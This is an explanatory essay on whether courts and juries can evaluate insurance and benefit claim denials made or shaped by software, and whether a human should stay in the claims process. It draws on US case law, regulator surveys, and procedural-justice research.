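# Whether judges and juries can evaluate algorithmic claims decisions, and whether a human should stay in the claims process

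## How a claim is decided, and who may later review the decision

An insurance claim is a request for payment, or for approval of a service, under an insurance policy or a public benefit program. Traditionally, an adjuster investigated the claim for the insurer to establish what happened, whether the policy covered it and how much was due, and then decided or recommended what to pay. Insurers and public agencies now use software for parts of this work, and a claimant who is refused may later ask a judge or jury to decide whether the refusal was lawful. This raises the questions of whether judges and juries can evaluate a decision that software made or shaped, and whether a person should stay in the claims process so that someone can answer for the result. The answers depend heavily on which body hears the dispute and what the software did.

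### One claim, from filing to outside review

Suppose a 79-year-old woman breaks her hip and moves from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing and rehabilitation. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, so a private insurer runs her benefits under Medicare, the US public health program for older and disabled people. The insurer has agreed to pay for two weeks. Near the end of the second week, the facility requests two more and attaches her therapy notes and her doctor's opinion.

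Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Utilization review is a broader term for an insurer's check that care is medically necessary, whether before, during or after treatment. In either case, the request first goes through triage. A clerk or a program confirms that the patient has coverage and that the file is complete, then sends simple cases toward quick approval and the rest to a nurse or doctor. Next, a reviewer, a program or both compare the patient's notes with the coverage criteria, such as whether she can climb stairs yet, and whether she still needs skilled care every day or could have a nurse visit her at home. If the decision goes against her, the insurer issues a denial, which is a decision to refuse, reduce or end payment. Statutes often call this an adverse determination. She can stay in the facility at her own expense, and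 the insurer sends her a letter with the reason for the denial and the deadline for an appeal.

The usual next step is an internal appeal, in which the insurer reviews the claim again, normally through someone who took no part in the first decision. (A Medicare patient whose nursing-home coverage is about to end can instead go straight to an outside reviewer, who rules within days.) Few people appeal. Carroll (2025), in a presentation for US state insurance legislators, cited figures from KFF, a health policy research organization, showing that patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. So roughly 10 of every 100 denials were reversed, while 88 stood because nobody contested them. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these figures don't show that four denials in five are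 wrong. But the disputes that reach any outside body, let alone a court, are a small and unrepresentative share of all denials.

If patients continue to appeal, the next review takes place outside the insurer. Medicare Advantage cases go to an independent organization under contract with Medicare, and most privately insured patients can request an independent medical review under federal or state law. These reviewers are mostly clinicians who read the case file and decide whether the patient needed the care. They have little reason to ask how the insurer reached its decision.

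### Who judges at the end

What happens after that depends on who was paying for the coverage.

The woman with the broken hip is a Medicare patient, so she can take her case to an administrative law judge, an official of the federal health department who holds a hearing, often by telephone, and can listen to her and her doctor. She can then appeal to an appeals council and, if enough money is at stake, to a federal court. The federal judge reads the written record to determine whether substantial evidence supports the agency's decision, rather than retrying the case. Social Security disability claims follow much the same path, and neither program gives the claimant a jury at any stage.

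If the patient had been younger and insured through a private employer, her claim would instead fall under ERISA, the US federal statute on employer benefit plans, which displaces most state-law claims over denied benefits. She could sue for the benefit itself, and perhaps for her lawyer's fees, but not for punitive damages. In most of these cases, a judge decides without a jury, using the file the insurer or plan compiled when it handled the claim. Many plans also give their administrator discretion to interpret the terms, and the judge then asks only whether the decision was reasonable, an easier standard for the insurer to meet than correctness.

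A jury becomes likely when she bought the coverage herself, for instance a long-term care policy, and sues under state law for bad faith, an insurer's unreasonable handling or denial of a claim. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, explains why US courts developed this kind of suit. Under ordinary contract law an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay risks little more than an order to pay what it already owed, and it keeps the money whenever the customer gives up; bad-faith law adds damages beyond the benefits in order to remove that temptation. One common test is whether the insurer refused to pay although its obligation was not "fairly debatable," and many states also demand proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis, or recklessly disregarded the possibility. (A handful of states go further and allow recovery for procedural bad faith, meaning bad faith in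 how the insurer handled the claim, even where the result was correct.)

Juries hear many kinds of claims disputes. In *Riley v. Travelers*, a 2019 Connecticut case that Schwarcz cites, the insurer had accused a homeowner of trying to burn down his own house, although a fire official had found the blaze accidental. The jury had to judge people, namely the accuser, the homeowner and the fire official who disagreed. It awarded the homeowner $1.5 million for breach of contract and emotional distress, and the state's highest court let the award stand.

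Civil juries are rare outside the United States, and most countries leave these disputes to judges or tribunals. In England, a person refused a state benefit can appeal to a tribunal, and an insurance customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service or sue before a judge sitting alone.

The forum also determines how much anyone can find out about how a claim was decided. In discovery, each side in a US lawsuit can compel the other to produce documents and testimony. In a bad-faith suit, these can include the insurer's internal guidelines, emails, contracts with software vendors, and sworn testimony from the employee who signed the denial. Judges usually allow little or no discovery in ERISA and Social Security cases because the record is already closed. A jury in a bad-faith case may therefore hear a good deal about a program that helped to deny a claim, while a judge reading an ERISA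 file may not learn that a program was involved unless the insurer happened to record its use. General statements about what "courts" can evaluate tend to overlook this difference.

### What the software does, and where a person may sit

Claims software comes in three broad kinds, and insurers often combine them.

The oldest kind of system applies rules that people wrote in advance. Schwarcz gives the example of Cigna, a health insurer whose PXDX system reportedly flags a claim when the diagnosis code and the treatment code do not match; property insurers have long used the program Xactimate to estimate repair costs. Someone with access to the rules can, at least in principle, trace any result by hand.

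Developers train machine-learning systems on data from past cases. The resulting model then predicts an outcome for a new case, or classifies it, without anyone having written down the steps. One such tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. For the woman with the broken hip, a model of this type might estimate seventeen days, based on her age, diagnosis, living situation and mobility. Car and home insurers similarly use image models to estimate damage from photographs.

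Language models are the newest of the three. Insurers use them to summarize claim files and draft letters to customers, a development Schwarcz calls perhaps the most troubling. A summary can affect the outcome without recommending anything. If the summary of the patient's notes omits a fall on her ninth day, the nurse who relies on it will judge her to be healthier than she is.

A person can also take part at different points in the process. A nurse may read the therapy notes and make the decision herself, with software doing only the clerical work, or software may propose a denial that a doctor then approves or overrides. Both arrangements put a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. An appeal officer sees a case only after the insurer has stopped paying, and only if the claimant appeals. On KFF's figures, if an insurer relied on appeals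 for its human judgment, no person would review about seven in eight prior authorization denials.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person is deciding a claim first or reviewing a system's output. Lemonade, a US insurer that sells renters, home, car and pet policies largely through chatbots, describes its claims staff's internal system in its annual report for 2025. When a specialist logs in, the system displays her assigned claims, instructions for the next steps, alerts about suspicious activity and, "when possible," a coverage determination. Whether she decides those claims or checks a decision would depend on how often she departs from what is on the screen.

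### How far automation has gone

The best figures for the United States come from surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. Each survey's headline number is easy to misread because it combines companies that use artificial intelligence with companies that only plan to use it or are exploring it.

| Insurance | Results published | Companies answering | Use, plan to use or plan to explore AI | Claims work |
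|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auto | December 2022 | 193 | 169 (88%) | 70% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 136 (70%) | 54% |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 86 (92%) | 31 companies (33%) with a system in production |

The first two rows come from the NAIC surveys of auto and home insurers. The health total comes from *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, which also gives 58% for life insurers. Humphreys warns that the surveys' definitions differ. The health and life surveys counted generalized linear models, a fairly simple family of statistical formulas, as AI, but the auto and home surveys did not, so the 92% for health and the 88% for auto are not directly comparable.

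In the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 78 of 93 companies (84%) said they were using AI in the winter of 2024–25. That figure covers AI used anywhere in their health business, including marketing. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* claims that 84% of health insurers use AI for "sensitive processes," including prior authorization, but the survey does not support this. Only 18 companies reported having a prior authorization system in production.

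Fewer companies reported using or considering AI to deny prior authorization requests than to approve them. Regulators asked the 76 companies selling individual policies about AI that reviews these requests in order to approve them. The wording, "currently use, plan to use, or is exploring the use of," covered companies at every stage, and 52 said yes. Of those, 29 had a system in production and the rest were at earlier stages such as research. (The 29 is inconsistent with the 18 above, and the NAIC staff do not reconcile them.) When asked the same question about denials, 9 companies said yes, of which 4 had a system in production and 5 were doing research. The NAIC's executive summary nevertheless states that 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations." That figure includes all 9 companies, though only 4, about 5% of the 76, had a system in production.

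This difference between approvals and denials appears to be deliberate. One insurer told the regulators that it had built its model to approve requests automatically or pass them to a person, but not to deny them. According to Schwarcz, property and auto insurers also generally insist that where AI might contribute to a denial or an underpayment, it only assists trained adjusters, who make the final decision, but these insurers disclose too little about their workflows for outsiders to check.

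The low figures for denial may be underestimates. The health survey's definition of AI excluded fixed rules, so an insurer whose written rules reject thousands of claims a day could truthfully say it did not use AI to deny them. The survey covered individual, group and student policies, but not Medicare Advantage, which insured the woman with the broken hip, or employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds. The insurers also reported their own answers, and nobody audited them, although the states' promise not to use the answers to judge compliance probably encouraged candor.

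The regulators also asked what share of each company's algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero and 21 answered 5%. The question counted algorithms, not claims, and a single algorithm may process most of a company's claims, so a company that answered 5% may still process most of them without human intervention. One respondent called the question "a very poorly worded inquiry," a criticism with some merit.

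According to its annual report, Lemonade had automated roughly 55% of its claims by December 31, 2025, with instant or near-instant processing from start to finish, and its claims bot took the customer's first report of a loss 96% of the time. Human specialists handle claims that the bot has no authority to settle or that raise concerns. Schwarcz reads the 55% as a share of approvals, which would fit the industry's usual position that full automation is for paying simple claims quickly. But Lemonade refers to "claims" and does not say how many of the automated ones it refused. Lemonade is also not a typical insurer, because it built its business around automation from the start.

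IBTimes UK reports that traditional Medicare, the part of the program that the government runs directly, also began a pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization in six states in January 2026. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, describes state regulators' plan to start testing insurers' use of AI for themselves in 2026, despite heavy criticism from the industry's trade groups.

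## The case for a human who can answer for the decision in court

An insurer or agency that denies a claim may have to defend the denial months or years later, before a judge or jury who had no part in it. The argument from later justification treats this prospect as a reason for a person to decide the claim, or at least to review it before the denial takes effect. It has five steps:

1. Insurers and agencies must later justify some denials to a judge or jury.
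2. Justifying a denial means giving reasons for it that the judge or jury can test.
3. A person who weighed the claim can give such reasons and answer questions about them.
4. Software cannot.
5. A person should therefore take part in deciding any claim whose denial may end up in court.

The argument applies to far more denials than the few that reach court, because nobody can tell at the time which ones claimants will contest. It applies less to approvals, since people seldom sue an insurer for paying in full. It is therefore compatible with software that pays simple claims and passes the rest to staff.

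The writers who come closest to this argument each support a different part of it. Citron, writing about public agencies in *Technological Due Process* (2008), would let software apply a fixed rule, such as a speed limit. She would keep a person wherever the law sets a standard, such as driving at a reasonable speed, because someone must then weigh the particular facts and explain the result. Ascher goes further in *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, contending that handing federal agencies' regulatory decisions to language models will not work. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, accepts that decisions need reasons, but not that software can never provide them. It proposes requiring a model's explanations to be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, and faithful to the reasoning the model actually followed.

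Lawyers who defend insurers recommend human judgment because it makes a denial easier to defend. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe this argument in *Humans in the Loop* without endorsing it. They take no common position on whether people or algorithms should decide, partly because, they say, they generally disagree with each other.

### Witnesses and cross-examination

The simplest legal reason for keeping a human in the process is that a person can testify. In a US trial, an ordinary witness may testify only about matters she knows personally, and the other side may cross-examine her. Suppose the patient with the broken hip had held a private long-term care policy and sued for bad faith. If a nurse had decided her claim, the patient's lawyer could ask whether the nurse read the therapy note about the fall on the ninth day, why she gave it so little weight, and what would have changed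 her mind. The jury could compare the nurse's answers with the file and the treating doctor's testimony.

The lawyer cannot question a program in this way. She can obtain its output and perhaps its records, and an expert may be able to run it again. A language model would answer if she asked it about the fall, but its answer would be newly generated text that nobody could treat as a recollection of how the model handled the claim.

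Human testimony is weaker evidence than this contrast suggests. A nurse who has handled thousands of claims since may remember nothing about this one and have to work out her reasons from the file, much as an outsider would. Many claims disputes also involve no live witnesses. Judges in ERISA and Social Security cases mostly read a closed record, and Citron notes that the Supreme Court has long been reluctant to probe the motives of agency decision makers. In those cases, the case for a human has to rest on written reasons.

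### Reasons given at the time

Courts hold US agencies to the reasons they gave when they acted. The rule comes from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a utility company's reorganization. The company's managers had bought preferred shares while the Commission was considering the reorganization plans. The Commission let other preferred shareholders convert their shares into stock in the new company, but required the managers to give up the shares they had bought at cost plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles courts had already established for trustees.

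The Court found that those principles did not extend that far. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order by citing the Commission's long experience with corporate reorganizations, but the Court refused to consider this ground because the Commission had not relied on it when it issued the order. The Court compared itself to an appeals court in a jury case. If the outcome depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and no jury has found it, the appeals judges can't find it themselves. Likewise, if Congress has left a judgment to an agency and the agency never made it, a court can't make it afterward.

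This duty is unusual. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that appeals courts uphold lower-court judgments that rest on wrong reasons. Judges still enforce the rule against agencies, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recently repeated that courts may not accept a justification that an agency's lawyers devise after the decision.

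Citron applies the rule to software with an example from Colorado, where programmers altered hundreds of established rules when they encoded them in the state's benefits system. She imagines a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts the woman as homeless, which could raise her food stamps, but the system does not. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives, and the system's records don't show which. If she sued, officials could ask the programmers, but under *Chenery* a court could not uphold the decision based on their answer.

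The rule supports the argument less than this example suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court said in the same opinion that it was not asking agencies to justify themselves in any particular manner, so a sufficiently clear record might satisfy the Court whether a person or an algorithm produced it. A successful challenge also does not guarantee a different result. When the case returned to the Court in 1947, the Commission had reconsidered and reached the same outcome for new reasons, and this time the Court upheld it. *Chenery Unmasked*, a law-review article, argues that the rule is too categorical because reasons given after a decision are sometimes sensible.

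Benefit claims also raise a difficulty of their own, because by the time a federal judge reads a Medicare or Social Security case, an administrative law judge has usually heard it afresh and written a decision. The federal judge reviews that decision, so *Chenery* can be satisfied even if nobody looked at the claim when the agency or insurer first denied it.

*Chenery* does not bind private insurers, but ERISA cases have a rough equivalent. The statute requires a benefit plan to give the specific reasons for a denial in writing and to offer a full and fair review. Several federal appeals courts have concluded that the plan may not then defend the denial with a reason it did not give the claimant. In *Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance* (2022), the Ninth Circuit faulted a trial judge for relying on doubts about the claimant's credibility to uphold a disability denial, when the insurer had not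 raised those doubts while handling the claim. Courts differ in how strictly they apply this limit. It is mainly meant to be fair to the claimant, who needs to know the objection while she can still add evidence to the file.

Both limits hold the decision maker to its stated reason, but neither ensures that this was the real reason. If an insurer stopped paying because of a model's estimate of seventeen days, and a clerk then wrote a letter citing the patient's progress on stairs, an ERISA judge would review the reason given in the letter.

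### What the insurer knew

Bad-faith law provides another reason to keep a human in the process in the many states where liability depends on what the insurer knew or recklessly disregarded. A company knows things through its employees. If a nurse read about the fall and denied the claim anyway, the jury can consider what she knew and whether she could honestly have thought the patient was ready to go home. If a program denied the claim and nobody opened the file, the insurer could argue that it had no guilty knowledge because no employee knew anything about the patient. That defense would become stronger the less its staff looked at claims.

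Courts do not have to accept such a defense. In *Anderson v. Continental Insurance* (1978), an influential early case, Wisconsin's highest court allowed juries to infer knowledge from an insurer's reckless indifference to the facts or to the proof its customer submitted. Under that approach, failing to open the file is evidence against the insurer. Claimants can also point to the executives who bought the program, who may have known how often its denials failed on appeal. But that knowledge would concern thousands of claims, and the jury would still have to decide what it implied about one patient. The knowledge requirement is therefore harder, but not impossible, to apply when nobody considered the claim.

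### What insurers' lawyers advise

Insurers' lawyers expect these questions and tell their clients to prepare for them. Frank Ramos, a partner at Goldberg Segalla, writes for CLM, a claims and litigation industry association, that the file should show that an adjuster reviewed the software's output and accepted or rejected it based on the facts. He predicts that courts "will not accept the absence of judgment," but he cites no such ruling.

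In *The Accountability Baseline*, Jacobs (2026), whose firm represents insurers, considers the "Rubber-Stamp Adjuster" the most dangerous witness in a bad-faith case. This adjuster enters the software's valuation and sends the refusal without reading the file. Zelle LLP's *AI Tools and Bad Faith Risk in Insurance Claim Handling* advises insurers to record what the tool contributed, whether anyone checked it against the evidence in the claim, and why the final decision was reasonable. Zelle also expects claimants to demand the tool's settings, the insurer's correspondence with the vendor, and records of how often staff overrode the tool.

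This advice is useful evidence of what experienced litigators fear, but poor evidence that adjusters' judgment improves decisions. Its aim is a file that stands up in court, and a well-advised adjuster could write thoughtful notes about a decision she barely considered. One of Jacobs's recommendations also fits denials badly. He says the most defensible file is often one in which a person overrode the software. In a suit over an outright denial, a recorded override would normally mean that the software recommended payment and the adjuster refused it, and few defense lawyers would want a jury to hear that. The recommendation makes more sense in a dispute about amount, where the adjuster may have raised the software's figure, but by less than the customer wanted.

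Claimants can benefit from what the lawyers fear. An adjuster under oath may have to admit that she never read the file, and the jury can then learn that the insurer's human review was nominal.

### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Whether a person in the claims process helps justify a decision depends on why that person is there. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that policymakers may want a human in the loop to play. The table lists them, with an invented claims example for each.

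| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual circumstances | A nurse notices that a summary omits a fall |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Staff halt a program that has begun rejecting every claim from one hospital |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An adjuster explains a denial to the customer and later to a jury |
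| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person rather than a data record | A reviewer hears the patient's own account before deciding |
| Accountability | Make someone answerable for the outcome | A named doctor takes responsibility for a denial |
| Stand-in | Show that the organization has done something about automation | Company policy requires a signature, whatever the signer does |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A doctor may sign only a limited number of denials a day |
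| Warm body | Preserve a job | A staffing agreement keeps adjusters in work |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A call-center worker enters a claim and reads out the result |

One person may play several of these roles, but each has different requirements. Someone who corrects errors needs the power to change the result. Crootof and colleagues observe that someone who justifies the result needs insight into how the system reached it, but not the power to change it. Without that insight, their explanation is little more than a rationalization.

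They also mention that reasons can make a decision seem more legitimate to the person it affects. They cite a study by Martin and Waldman, which found that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate as AI's role in them grew, although how the data had been collected mattered far more. This evidence is about whether a claimant accepts an explanation, and she may accept a false one.

Crootof and colleagues would hold an adjuster responsible if she had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. If she lacks these, she may serve as what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge," taking the blame that belongs to the people who designed or bought the system. In insurance, the company usually pays the damages for bad faith, so the adjuster is more likely to lose her reputation or her job than her savings. But if a trial concentrates on her carelessness, the jury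 may have little time to consider the conduct of the executives who gave her four minutes per claim.

Having a person in the process can also make a denial harder to contest. Crootof and colleagues note that successful US challenges to government algorithms have mostly concerned procedure, and that adding a human undermines the complaint that a machine decided alone. An agency that wants protection from lawsuits therefore has a reason to include a person even if she changes nothing. The argument from later justification depends on that person exposing the decision to scrutiny, but a nominal reviewer may shield it from scrutiny, at least until a claimant's lawyer can question her.

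### From explaining a decision to making it

The five-step argument has a gap, because its premises show that someone must be able to explain a denial but not that the same person must have decided it. Under US procedure, a company can name a representative, who need not have taken part in the events, to testify about what the organization knows. Ramos expects such representatives to explain both the facts of the claim and how the insurer uses its software. An outside expert can describe how the program works. Courts don't require a bank to have a clerk calculate the interest on every loan so that someone can testify about it later. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers several possible grounds for a general right to a human decision, including reason-giving, and finds that none supports it.

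Expert testimony is expensive, and Citron shows why courts may undervalue it. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, judges decide how much procedure an agency owes someone by weighing that person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a coding error that costs each of 2,000 people $400. A judge who looks at one claimant compares $50,000 with $400 and refuses to require the expert. But the gain across all the cases is $800,000, and once programmers have fixed the error, applying the fix to later cases costs almost nothing. Citron argues that judges should count the benefit across all the cases. If they did, experts could more often explain the software in court, which weakens the argument that a human must decide claims so that someone can explain the decisions.

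The argument needs the further premise that when a denial depends on judgment, the court must test the reasons for which someone actually refused the claim, and that those reasons exist only if a person formed them before refusing. A representative can report such reasons if an adjuster wrote them down, but not if nobody had any.

Whether courts must test reasons of this kind depends on the case. Under *Chenery*, the ERISA limits and the knowledge element of bad faith, courts focus, though imperfectly, on what the decision maker relied on or knew at the time. But in a plain contract claim, the court decides for itself whether the policy covered the patient's care, and her doctor can testify about her condition without knowing how the insurer reached its decision. The same is true of ERISA cases in which the plan gives its administrator no discretion and the judge considers the claim afresh.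 In these cases the added premise is false, so it can't support the inference that a person must have decided.

The premise is also weak for much rule-based software. If a program rejects a claim because the customer's policy had lapsed, the reason existed before anyone filed the claim. People wrote the rule, a record can show that the program applied it, and a representative can explain both. Citron would make such explanations possible by requiring each system to keep an audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind every small decision and of who entered the facts. Agencies could then give proper notice, and courts could review what happened. She would also require hearing officers to explain in detail how far they relied on the system, partly to counter automation bias. Colorado's system kept no such trail, and Calo and Citron recall in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that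 this made automated benefit decisions difficult to challenge. But better records can solve that problem without requiring a human to make the decision.

Records help less when a rule replaces a judgment. "Medically necessary" is a standard in Citron's sense. An insurer might encode it as a limit of fourteen days of care for a hip fracture, and the doctor who chose the limit could give good reasons for it, but they would concern hip fracture patients in general. If the policy promises care for as long as the individual patient needs it, someone still has to consider whether she is an exception, which the doctor never did.

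The premise is stronger for learned models. No one wrote down the steps by which a model arrives at seventeen days. Its developers can testify about the training data and the error rate, and an expert may offer an explanation produced afterward, but that explanation may not match what caused the output. The insurer can still state one reason based on the estimate, which is that similar patients usually leave by then. The patient can answer that she differs from them. If nobody at the insurer considered that difference before denying the claim, a court has no judgment on that point to review.

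Language models complicate this because they can write reasons before the denial takes effect. According to another post on Notice & Comment, they quickly produce convincing prose even on technical matters, so their explanation of a denial would look contemporaneous and complete. But it may not describe how the model reached its result, so requiring faithful explanations matters more here than requiring timely ones. If developers could reliably meet the requirement for faithfulness, the case for a human decision maker would be much weaker, though an adjuster would still be easier to cross-examine.

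Even with the added premise, the argument does not always require a person to make the first decision. ERISA claimants must normally complete the plan's internal appeal before they sue, so a person who considered the appeal properly could supply the reasons that the court reviews. Juries in bad-faith cases look at how the insurer handled the claim from the start, so the case for an early human decision is stronger there. But most patients never appeal a prior authorization denial. Their denials will not reach a court, so if these patients are owed a person's attention, it must be for another reason.

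## The case that claimants are owed a human decision

Suppose the woman with the broken hip really was ready to go home when her insurer stopped paying, but a program issued the denial and nobody at the insurer opened her file. The denial was correct, so she lost no benefit her plan had promised. The argument from later justification is of little help to her, because she has no good case to take to court. Schwarcz believes the insurer still wronged her. In his view, a fair process is part of what insurers owe people, and she did not get one.

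If he is right, insurers owe a person's attention to everyone whose claim they refuse, reduce or delay, including the many people who never appeal.

### Harms that remain when the denial is correct

Schwarcz first describes a harm to dignity. When an insurer refuses a claim that no one has considered, the claimant has been "judged without being seen." The refusal implies that neither she nor her loss deserves another person's attention, even if the insurer is later proved right.

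She also loses what Schwarcz calls a voice in the process. A patient who uploads her therapy notes to a portal has submitted evidence, but on his account she has not been heard unless somebody can grasp what the notes mean for her and respond.

The last harm is to her relationship with the insurer. People buy insurance as a promise of protection, and insurers advertise it as one. An insurer that automatically refuses a claim after a fire or an illness may owe no money and still break the rest of that promise. Schwarcz thinks the timing makes this worse, because people look hardest for signs of how others regard them when they feel vulnerable. He cites studies of psychiatric patients facing involuntary commitment, which found that whether patients felt coerced depended heavily on whether staff had listened to them and treated them with respect, regardless of the outcome.

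Opacity makes all of this worse. A patient who doesn't know what information the program used can't tell what she needs to answer, so her chance to speak is less useful. If she can't find out whether anyone looked at her file, she can't tell whether the insurer gave her any consideration, judge its motives, or decide whether to trust it. Claims handling was opaque before insurers used AI, but Schwarcz argues that AI makes it more so, because machine-learning models are hard to interpret, even for the companies that run them, and because insurers treat their use of these models as a trade secret.

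Opacity also creates a problem for Schwarcz's argument. If the harm lies in the message that a machine's refusal sends, a claimant who doesn't know a machine was involved isn't harmed in that way. A language model could write her a warm, attentive letter, and she might feel well treated. Schwarcz could reply that the insurer owed her real consideration and withheld it, whether or not she found out. This version of the argument is stronger, but research on how people feel about machines cannot establish what insurers owe people.

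### Bad faith without a wrong denial

US law currently offers almost nothing to someone whose claim the insurer correctly refused. In nearly every state, a claimant who sues for bad faith must show at least that the insurer got the coverage decision wrong. Schwarcz cites *Walker v. Life Insurance Company of North America*, a 2023 federal appeals court decision. The error need not itself amount to bad faith, but if the decision was correct, she cannot win by proving that the insurer handled her claim carelessly.

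Some states are stricter. In Iowa, a bad-faith case centers on the insurer's unreasonable refusal to pay. Poor handling counts only as an additional factor, or as evidence of the insurer's knowledge or recklessness. Schwarcz's example is *Bellville v. Farm Bureau Mutual Insurance* (2005).

Washington is among the few states that allow a claim for procedural bad faith alone. In *Coventry Associates v. American States Insurance* (1998), its highest court let customers sue over a bad-faith investigation even if the insurer was right that the policy did not cover the loss.

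Schwarcz wants courts to treat heavily automated denials, made without meaningful human review, as powerful evidence of procedural bad faith. In Washington, this would require no new kind of lawsuit. Judges would only have to accept that denying a claim by machine is one way of handling it badly. He suggests that courts in other states could follow Washington's example for automated denials and let claimants sue without showing that the insurer owed them anything. Alternatively, they could keep their present rules but treat the automation as prima facie evidence of recklessness, which would establish recklessness unless the insurer rebutted it.

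The milder change would weaken an insurer's defense that it had no guilty knowledge because none of its employees had looked at the claim. In a state like Iowa, it would probably matter most where the insurer had no reasonable ground for refusing to pay and the parties disagree about what it knew. It would not help a claimant whose claim was correctly denied, although her case separates Schwarcz's argument from ordinary bad-faith law. Only the bolder change would let her sue, and Schwarcz does not say how much a court should award her.

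He does offer a precedent for correcting a bad process without proof that it changed the result. In *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that appeals courts should ordinarily correct a sentence based on a miscalculated guideline range, even though the trial judge remained free to impose the same sentence. But the defendant won a new sentencing, not damages. The closest equivalent for a claimant would be an order that a person consider her claim afresh. That would cost the insurer far less than a jury award and would match the wrong more closely.

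### Markets, premiums and employer plans

Schwarcz argues that insurance buyers can't make an informed choice between human review and a cheaper automated insurer, because they know almost nothing about how companies handle claims and few imagine a future dispute in any detail when shopping for a policy. An economist might object that the law doesn't need to intervene, since competition should lead some company to offer human review if people value it more than it costs, but that depends on buyers being able to make this choice. Schwarcz adds that trust in insurance is partly a shared good, so a company that denies claims by machine may damage confidence in the whole industry while bearing only part of the loss. People who distrust insurance may then buy too little of it, go without care that their policy would have covered, or fight hopeless disputes.

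The point about shared trust supports a duty to provide human review, but the point about ignorance supports a weaker rule just as well, one requiring insurers to tell buyers, and anyone whose claim they refuse, whether a person decides claims.

A duty of human review would also cost money, and Schwarcz accepts that bad-faith law in general has raised the price of insurance. Class actions could add to the expense. Courts rarely let claimants sue together for ordinary bad faith, because the reasonableness of each denial depends on its own facts. But everyone in a category of claims would raise the same questions about whether the insurer sent the whole category through one program and what its reviewers actually did, so one lawsuit could cover thousands of denials. Insurers with sound procedures might settle to avoid the risk, particularly because, as Schwarcz concedes, nobody has yet drawn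 a workable line between meaningful and nominal review. Human review may also make some decisions less accurate.

He answers that fairer treatment and greater trust may be worth a somewhat higher premium. The law already sets minimum protections in insurance so that companies compete on price without cutting them, and insurers could limit the cost by automating full payments and reserving staff for refusals. He also observes that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper coverage with fully automated decisions. This last point is weak because he himself thinks buyers pay little attention to claims handling, and an insurer would probably not advertise how it refuses claims even if customers would accept the method. It is hard to say whether the benefits justify the higher premium without an estimate of the added cost.

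ERISA is the limit on his proposal that Schwarcz can do least about. The statute governs the employer plans that provide health coverage to more than 150 million Americans. Supreme Court rulings beginning with *Pilot Life Insurance v. Dedeaux* (1987) bar people in these plans from suing for bad faith under state law, whatever they call the claim. His proposal would therefore apply mainly to home and car insurance, individual health policies, and life and disability coverage bought outside work. He acknowledges that this leaves out the setting with the clearest evidence of fully automated denials. Congress or federal regulators would have to act there, and he hopes that state courts' rulings would give them facts and legal concepts to work with. That is a reasonable plan for reform, but it would not help people in employer plans until the federal government acted.

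### What people regard as a fair process

Schwarcz bases his account of the harms on research into procedural justice, which examines what makes people regard a process as fair. Thibaut and Walker, who helped found the field in the 1970s, thought people want a say because it may win them a better result. Tyler, the field's central figure, gathered evidence that people also care about the process for its own sake. They are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them, and to obey the authority that made it, if they think the process was fair. They judge its fairness by whether they had a chance to speak, whether they were treated with respect, and whether the decision maker seemed neutral and well-intentioned. The leading explanation is that people take such treatment as a sign of their standing in a community.

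*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews this research and draws out two findings that bear on claims. People tend to rate a process as fairer if they can speak and believe that someone is really listening, even when what they say has little influence. They also respond well to reasons that seem sincere and specific. Most of the research concerned human authorities, so it could not show whether people would accept a hearing or an explanation from a machine.

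### Experiments with human and machine judges

Chen and colleagues tested this in two experiments with US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read about John Smith, who lost his case. In the first experiment, he lost an arbitration over a refund for a $2,500 camera, was denied bail on a drug charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that someone could trace how each factor had affected it. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

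| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2020 | March 2021 |
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Cases | Refund, bail, sentencing | Bail only |
| Effect of an algorithm deciding instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Effect of a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Effect of an interpretable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People clearly saw the algorithm as less fair, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The difference was about 0.35 points for the camera refund, the case most like an insurance claim. It was larger for bail and sentencing, but that increase could be due to chance.

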